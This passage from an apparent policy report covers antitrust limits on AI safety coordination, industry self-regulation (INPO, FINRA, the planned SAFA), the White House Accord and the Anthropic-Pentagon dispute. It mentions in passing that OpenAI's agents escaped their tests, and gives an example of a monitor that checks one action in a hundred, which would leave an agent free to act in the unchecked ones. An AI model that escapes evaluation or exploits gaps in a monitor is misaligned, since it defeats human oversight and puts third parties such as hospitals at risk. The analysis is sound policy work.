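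In April, after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against attempts to copy their models, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, about the cooperation. Assefi would say only that the department monitors the AI industry and that he was open to "creative solutions" that did not excuse unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

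Senators first tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record lists an amendment to the bill that Schiff and Banks submitted on 13 July, which was probably the exemption. Ten days later they introduced the exemption as a separate bill, which went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived later negotiations.

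Dario Amodei made the subject much more prominent on 12 September with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He was worried that companies were using AI to build stronger AI faster than safety research could keep up, and he pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight summarises:

- Embedded evaluators: outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, like the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others.
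- Coordination among developers in democratic countries: companies would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate might have to pass further tests before its developer went on. The limits could also cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.
- Global coordination: governments, including undemocratic ones, would accept limits that inspectors could verify.

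The first step raises few antitrust problems, because each company can invite evaluators on its own. The second step could range from a common test to a limit on computing power. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

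A waiver of this kind is hard to get. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but the Mondaq briefing points out that an agency cannot create an exemption that no statute provides. Only Congress could give the developers broad protection from their customers' lawsuits, unless the president used the Defense Production Act. A waiver for conversations also might not cover a resulting agreement.

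Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself, and promised to admit independent evaluators too. But Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying he did "not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". Altman and Amodei may have disagreed less than it seemed, because Altman's promise about evaluators needed no agreement with anyone, while Amodei wanted permission for the more ambitious second step.

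The current and former officials who responded were sceptical. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote on 14 September that existing laws covered dangerous products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". The next day the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. He had complained that withdrawing the old guidelines "left millions of businesses in the dark", so he was not opposed to guidance in general.

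On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who had taken over the Justice Department's antitrust work in June, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had yet asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His predecessor under Biden, Jonathan Kanter, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

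Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, in a proposed class action on behalf of subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence they cite the public replies to the essay and the July statement by AI employees. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

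The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Courts have long held that it isn't enough for competitors to act alike, and several chief executives who publicly say the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised one another anything. OpenAI's pauses also had another explanation, since its own agents had escaped from their tests. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine probably protects the July statement because it asked the government to act. The plaintiffs would also have to put a value on better models that nobody has released. Private messages between the companies could strengthen the plaintiffs' case if they show a deal.

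Even if the suit fails, it may discourage some conversations about safety, because lawyers at the four defendants have probably told executives to be careful about what they say to one another.

The companies' requests had grown by October. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond sharing information about threats, which the officials had said was already legal.

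None of this had been settled by early December 2026. The press had apparently reported no ruling in the class action, and the agencies had apparently issued no new guidance on AI. Congressional negotiators had not agreed on the final defence bill in November, but Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that lawmakers hoped to pass it by the end of the year.

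### What a few experts thought

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether competitors that slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities for safety reasons need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven anonymous answers. Two rejected an exemption and did not ask for guidance. Four rejected an exemption but thought guidance was useful or might be needed. One said explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

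A business lobby chose these seven people, so they are not a representative sample of antitrust lawyers, and their reasons are more useful than the count. One wanted prompt replies to requests for business review letters, but warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition, and preferred guidance to an exemption because the agencies could withdraw guidance more easily. But guidance that is easy to withdraw is less useful to a company that has to plan several years ahead.

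### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions limits on "technical development". A joint slowdown would fit those words even more closely than it fits section 1 of the Sherman Act. The European Commission doesn't have to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that it is enough to show that companies coordinated informally or exchanged certain information. Two developers that privately told each other their release plans could therefore violate Article 101 without having promised anything.

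In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The carmakers held back a technology that would have protected the public, but an agreement between AI developers to hold back one that might endanger the public would not become legal just because of that difference.

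EU law provides a more explicit way to justify an agreement. The companies have to show that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no more restrictions than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a benefit such as cleaner air can count if the people who receive it are largely the same people who buy the product. AI developers could try a similar argument about preventing cyberattacks, especially in countries where most people use AI models. Nobody knows whether the Commission would accept it for a slowdown.

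### A real obstacle or an excuse

*AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examines how competition law, mainly in the EU, applies to several ways AI developers might cooperate. One is OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI, and help it instead. The paper concludes that competition law could hinder some cooperation that makes AI safer, but that companies and authorities could manage much of the conflict by designing the cooperation carefully.

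Recent events mostly support the view that competition law leaves AI developers room to work together on safety. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement on sharing threats in 2025 without an exemption, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for weeks before Amodei asked for a waiver. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Competition law is therefore a weak excuse for not sharing a jailbreak or joining a common test, particularly for a developer that has never asked the Justice Department for a business review letter.

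Competition law can still discourage cooperation that it allows. A company's lawyers have to consider what a jury might decide years later, and the class action shows how quickly a public call for cooperation can lead to a suit. The Forum's director has asked for clearer guidance on what members can share, which suggests they are holding something back. Excessive caution also puts outsiders at risk. If a developer's lawyer advises it not to warn its rivals, the developer avoids a small legal risk, but a hospital may remain exposed to an attack.

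Guidance that covers jailbreaks, test results and incidents involving AI agents would remove much of this uncertainty and would not need Congress. It could also state that each company must decide separately when to release its models. A joint slowdown is different because its whole purpose is to restrict competition, and careful design can't remove that restriction. Developers that want a slowdown would do better to ask for a law requiring one, which they can do together without an exemption.

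## Industry bodies that set and enforce standards

Developers that want a common safety rule can ask a legislature for one or create an organisation to write and enforce it. A self-regulatory body is run or funded by an industry, sets rules for its members and may enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one for frontier AI, and six companies have signed a looser agreement at the White House. Other industries have tried self-regulation, and the results have varied widely.

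### What a self-regulatory body needs

A body that can change what companies do needs six things:

- Entry rules: who may join and who has to. If the most careless developer stays out, criminals can still use its model.
- Standards: requirements specific enough that two inspectors would usually reach the same verdict.
- Inspection: people with enough skill and access to find out what a member is really doing.
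- Penalties: consequences for members that fall short, such as fines, publicity or expulsion.
- Funding: enough money to hire good inspectors, from a source that a member can't cut off after a bad report.
- Outside power: a regulator, insurer or large customer that makes leaving the body costly.

The outside pressure that keeps developers in an industry body limits how severe the body's penalties can be. If the body fines a developer $50 million, but leaving would cost the developer only $10 million through damage to its reputation, the developer will leave instead of paying.

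In the precaution game, if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine had to exceed $16 million to make a firm comply whatever its rival did. Leaving the industry body would also have to cost the firm more than $16 million. An industry body can rarely impose such a cost by itself, but a government can by letting only members sell their products.

### Nuclear power: INPO

In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania destroyed one company's reactor and damaged public trust in all the others. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities believed another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

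INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who can take good ideas back to their own plants. The team watches the operators work, examines records and tells the managers what it found. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it tells the chief executives how their plants compare. Rees found that embarrassment in front of their peers was a strong motive for improvement.

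The utilities also have financial reasons to stay in INPO. The insurer they jointly own requires INPO membership and considers INPO's evaluations when setting premiums. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a plant down.

INPO needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's help at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. It had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left.

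Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply during the 1980s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after Three Mile Island. AI developers would find INPO's approach harder to copy. Most utilities had a monopoly in their territory, so they lost no customers by helping a neighbour run a better plant, but an AI developer that helps a rival may lose sales.

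### Chemicals: Responsible Care

The chemical industry created a much weaker system. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American chemical trade association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accident prevention and other safety matters. Members reported on their own progress. For more than a decade the association did not require outside inspections, and in practice it did not expel members that fell short.

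Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and line of business, and checked whether members improved faster than non-members.

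Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to join, possibly because membership that requires no changes is most useful to a company with a bad reputation.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion for 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that membership greatly reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. If so, self-regulation without inspectors works best where companies already have a reason to be careful, and is least likely to prevent harm to third parties.

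The association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s, after the period these studies covered. Evidence from another programme suggests that certification can help. Outside auditors check whether companies meet ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with the certificate cut their emissions more than those without it.

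The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who hires the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

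### Finance: FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches for market manipulation and settles disputes, and member fees fund it, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a firm that FINRA expels can't legally continue in that business. Leaving would therefore cost a firm much more than almost any fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals from FINRA members and can punish FINRA if it doesn't do its job.

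Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938 but did not make membership compulsory until 1983. Before then, firms had a reason to join because members of FINRA's predecessor gave trade discounts only to one another. This was the kind of selective incentive that Olson thought large groups needed.

FINRA has weaknesses too. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment advice business outside their authority. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that public representatives can also have conflicts of interest.

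Courts also limit what a private body can do unsupervised. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to take a developer's models off the market would presumably need similar government review.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

FINRA is the model for the most ambitious plan in AI. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most powerful models. According to Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, it would work in stages:

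1. The body chooses a set of tests and a threshold. Any model that scores above it counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
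4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The companies would provide most of the body's money. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they built a frontier model. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

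Until the tests became compulsory, developers would have little to lose by staying out. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Hassabis expected them to want the prestige of belonging to the frontier group. That prestige might attract a company that expects to pass, but one that expects to fail could avoid embarrassment by not submitting its model.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted more government power. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. TechCentral pointed out that Hassabis had not explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

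The White House considered a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, under which the SEC would have overseen the new body. The federal energy regulator already supervises a private body that writes rules for the power grid, so Fortune (2026) was wrong to call the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. Congress gave each agency this authority for a particular industry, so an AI body with compulsory membership would almost certainly need a new law.

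The White House plan then stalled. Officials had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The talks had begun after he published his proposal in July. On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies wanted to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority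 for Frontier AI (SAFA).

According to 李, the working group planned four functions for SAFA:

- to support outside testing of models before release
- to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- to specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- to accredit auditors.

The group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers were also unclear.

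The people under discussion for leadership posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, investor David Friedberg, and two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan from the Trump administration and Arati Prabhakar from the Biden administration. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, founder of the research group METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano would probably need to give up his board seat, because he would be advising a body that judges OpenAI.

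Meta and many developers of open models would be outside SAFA's first round of assessments. They could come under its standards later if their models crossed the threshold, though it isn't clear how SAFA would bind a company that had never agreed to join. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would create a barrier for competitors that had no part in writing its standards, especially makers of open models.

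By early December 2026 the three companies had apparently not announced a launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan. Hassabis may now have more time for it. He stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind, and has said he will spend more time on policy, according to The National.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is already in place, but its terms are less demanding. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk signed for their companies, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.

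The text is only 308 words long, according to Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
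2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards. But the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, as Kumari observed in *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

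The auditor's task is also narrow. As in Illinois, the auditor measures a company against its own plan. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to check one in every hundred of its agents' actions. An auditor could confirm that the monitor works as designed, even if an agent could break into a hospital's network during the 99 actions it doesn't check.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

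| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Journalists will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor by the end of the year. They will find it harder to judge the minimum standards unless the companies publish them.

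### What anyone can enforce

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The government therefore can't fine a company just for ignoring it, though the accord could still have some legal effect through existing laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that this mattered to the consumer's decision. The FTC would have a strong case against a developer that told customers an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when it had never hired one. The case would be much weaker if the developer had hired a competent auditor and its model still escaped, because a precaution's failure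 doesn't necessarily mean the company lied about it. A promise only to "aim" to do something is also hard to enforce.

The FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first deception of this kind. But it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

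This power does little for third parties. The FTC can't make a company promise anything, and a company that openly withdraws a promise is no longer deceiving anyone about it. The law protects consumers misled by a false claim, and a hospital patient who had never heard of the developer's safety policy did not rely on it. The patient would still benefit if fear of the FTC made the developer keep its word.

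The accord's board committees could also affect directors' legal liability. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious trouble. An auditor's report that a model keeps escaping from its tests would make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know. But any damages would normally go to the company, not to the people its model had harmed.

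SAFA's rules could be easier to enforce than the accord if members signed a contract that allowed SAFA to inspect and fine them. A court could then order a member to pay a fine. But the contract would also have to require long notice before a member resigns, or a developer could leave as soon as it expected a bad inspection.

### The missing parts

The table applies the six parts to both arrangements. The entries for SAFA depend on press reports and could change before it launches.

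| Part | SAFA | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rules | Undecided, with Meta and many makers of open models outside at first | Six signatories and no duty for anyone else to join |
| Standards | Planned for outside testing, incident reports and auditors | Four general controls, with minimum standards due in January |
| Inspection | Accredited auditors and perhaps SAFA's own tests | An auditor that each company chooses |
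| Penalties | None announced | None |
| Funding | Probably from the members | Each company pays for its own controls and auditor |
| Outside power | None planned at launch | Political pressure, and the FTC if a company deceives consumers |

Neither arrangement has penalties or a strong outside regulator. SAFA could write penalties into its contracts, but it can't create a regulator. Without one, it would have inspections like INPO's but no government agency that could order a shutdown, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Peach Bottom.

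A large customer could supply some of the missing pressure. If a developer earned $500 million a year from the US government, and the government bought only from members in good standing, the developer would pay a substantial fine rather than give up its membership. Insurers could also help, but they have less reason to demand inspections if AI developers rarely have to pay for harm to outsiders. A nuclear utility's insurer cares how well the plant is run because the utility can lose a reactor worth billions. Developers could also agree to shut non-members out of cloud computing or other services, but this would carry a serious antitrust risk.

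Another weakness is that outside evaluators now depend on each company's permission for access, which they usually get for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. They also suggest that companies could pay for shared testing equipment while neutral sources pay for writing the standards, to keep industry money away from the people who define what counts as safe.

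A body with early access to every leading model would also be a valuable target for spies, who could learn which models can attack a power grid, and how. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want separate levels of disclosure from the start, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. FINRA has never had to protect information that dangerous, so the AI body would need to design this system itself.

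### Whether voluntary bodies delay laws

Critics worry that a voluntary body will persuade politicians they no longer need to act. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can forestall a law by improving just enough that the public no longer finds the law worth campaigning for.

Suppose a safety law would be worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 4. The public would gain 6, so it campaigns. Now suppose the industry adopts voluntary standards worth 7. The law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. Both sides are better off, because the public ends up with 7 instead of 6 and the companies avoid a stricter law.

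This changes if the public overestimates the standards. If they seem worth 7 but are worth 2, the public still stops campaigning and ends up 4 worse off than it would have been with the law. King and Lenox's results suggest this mistake is easy to make, because Responsible Care looked impressive on paper.

Some people have already treated the White House Accord as a substitute for law. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law".

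Voluntary promises can also depend on who is in office. After the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to President Biden. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. A company that declines to comment may still keep its promise, but an outsider can't count on it.

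Supporters argue that a voluntary body can work out standards that a legislature later adopts. California did something like this with the safety frameworks that leading companies were already publishing. The accord's signatories accepted that turning their four controls into law might eventually make sense. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a similar path. The institute hopes that the practices it develops with companies will later inform formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements itself.

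The companies planning SAFA also say they still want legislation. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. On the day OpenAI confirmed the talks, it backed the catastrophic-risk bill that senators were negotiating, NDTV Profit reported. The companies can show they mean this by continuing to lobby for a law after SAFA opens.

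The history of the American power grid supports both sides. After a large blackout in 1965, utilities created a council to write reliability standards, which remained voluntary for decades. The council itself came to support binding rules in the 1990s, but Congress did not pass them. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that utilities had violated several of the voluntary standards.

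Congress made reliability standards for the power grid compulsory in 2005, after a disaster, although good voluntary standards already existed. Two years later the federal energy regulator approved 83 standards, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. It could move that quickly because engineers had already done much of the work, and many of the standards were based on the old voluntary rules.

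SAFA could reduce the risk of delay by publishing its results, so that the public could judge how effective the voluntary standards were. INPO keeps its grades secret because plant managers speak more openly when their mistakes won't be made public. That secrecy is less harmful in nuclear power, where a government agency also inspects every plant. SAFA would operate without such an agency, so it should publish each developer's grade and keep confidential only the details that would help an attacker.

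## Joint action against misuse of AI by governments

An industry standards body works best when a government supports it. But governments can also misuse AI, and they can write the law and punish a supplier that refuses to help. Developers' options for joint action depend on how the government is using AI.

A foreign state may use an AI model to attack people, as the China-linked group GTG-1002 did with Claude. Developers can close the attackers' accounts, warn one another and help fix the targeted software. Their own governments want them to do this, and they lose little business by doing it.

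A government may also buy AI for surveillance or for the use of force, and a developer that refuses to sell may lose the sale to a rival. Developers can jointly ask for laws on what agencies may do with AI, and each can publish what it will and won't sell.

If a government orders a developer to remove a model's limits, the developer can't simply turn down the business, but it can challenge the order in court, and other companies can file briefs in support.

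### When a refusal changes the outcome

Suppose a police force wants a model that identifies everyone at a protest, and five developers sell one that could do it. If one developer refuses, the police buy from another, and the protesters are still identified. Criminals can also switch models, but a government can offer large contracts to developers that agree.

Refusals matter more when few suppliers qualify. If each of the five developers has a 50% chance of refusing and they decide independently, all five refuse about 3% of the time. If only two have the necessary security clearance, both refuse 25% of the time.

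Refusals also matter when a government is slow to replace the supplier. Suppose the police need six months to switch suppliers, and each month there is a 5% chance that a court or legislature stops the project. The refusal then creates a 26% chance that the project is stopped before it starts. This works only if the refusal is public, because judges and legislators can't respond to a project they have never heard of.

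A refusal can even increase the harm. If a developer won't let the military use its model to choose targets because the model makes too many mistakes, the military might use one that makes more. The developer may still have a moral reason not to take part, but its refusal would not protect the people who might be attacked.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things. It prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill people without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District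 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders staff to put "any lawful use" into all the Pentagon's AI contracts. |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he will label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. |
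| 26 February | Dario Amodei publicly refuses on Anthropic's behalf. |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. |
| 4 March | Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal. |
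| 9 March | Anthropic sues. |

The dispute began over a purchase, but Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act would have turned it into an order.

#### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that soldiers must be able to rely on a model during an operation, because people could die if Claude refused a lawful request in battle. Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Michael also said that, at a meeting that December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

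An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Officials took the executive's questioning as a sign that the company might object to later operations.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly train new restrictions into a future model, and that testing would not reveal them. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The Pentagon also said ordinary purchasing rules were not enough, because Claude could still reach it through other contractors' products.

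#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. Its limits on these two uses were only contract terms. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what officials asked it.

Anthropic also responded to the Pentagon's examples. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's use in the military operation.

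Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic objected to the punishment, which it expected to cost billions of dollars in revenue if all the measures took effect.

#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explain how the rulings differ.

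| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can open limits on a model's use be a supply chain risk? | No, because the law is about sabotage and subversion | Yes, because training a model to refuse tasks "manipulates" it, whatever the motive |
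| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural mistakes | Serious | Harmless |

The courts could reach different conclusions about supply chain risk because the two laws define it differently. The courts disagreed more directly about the Pentagon's motive. Judge Rita Lin, in California, pointed out that Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and announced the designation before Michael wrote the risk assessment. Michael's email about a deal also made little sense if he thought Anthropic was a danger to national security.

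The appeals court gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement about security. It found the Pentagon's fear of a refusal during active operations reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference under the law. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

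For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, so contractors can use Claude for unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

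#### What Anthropic's rivals did

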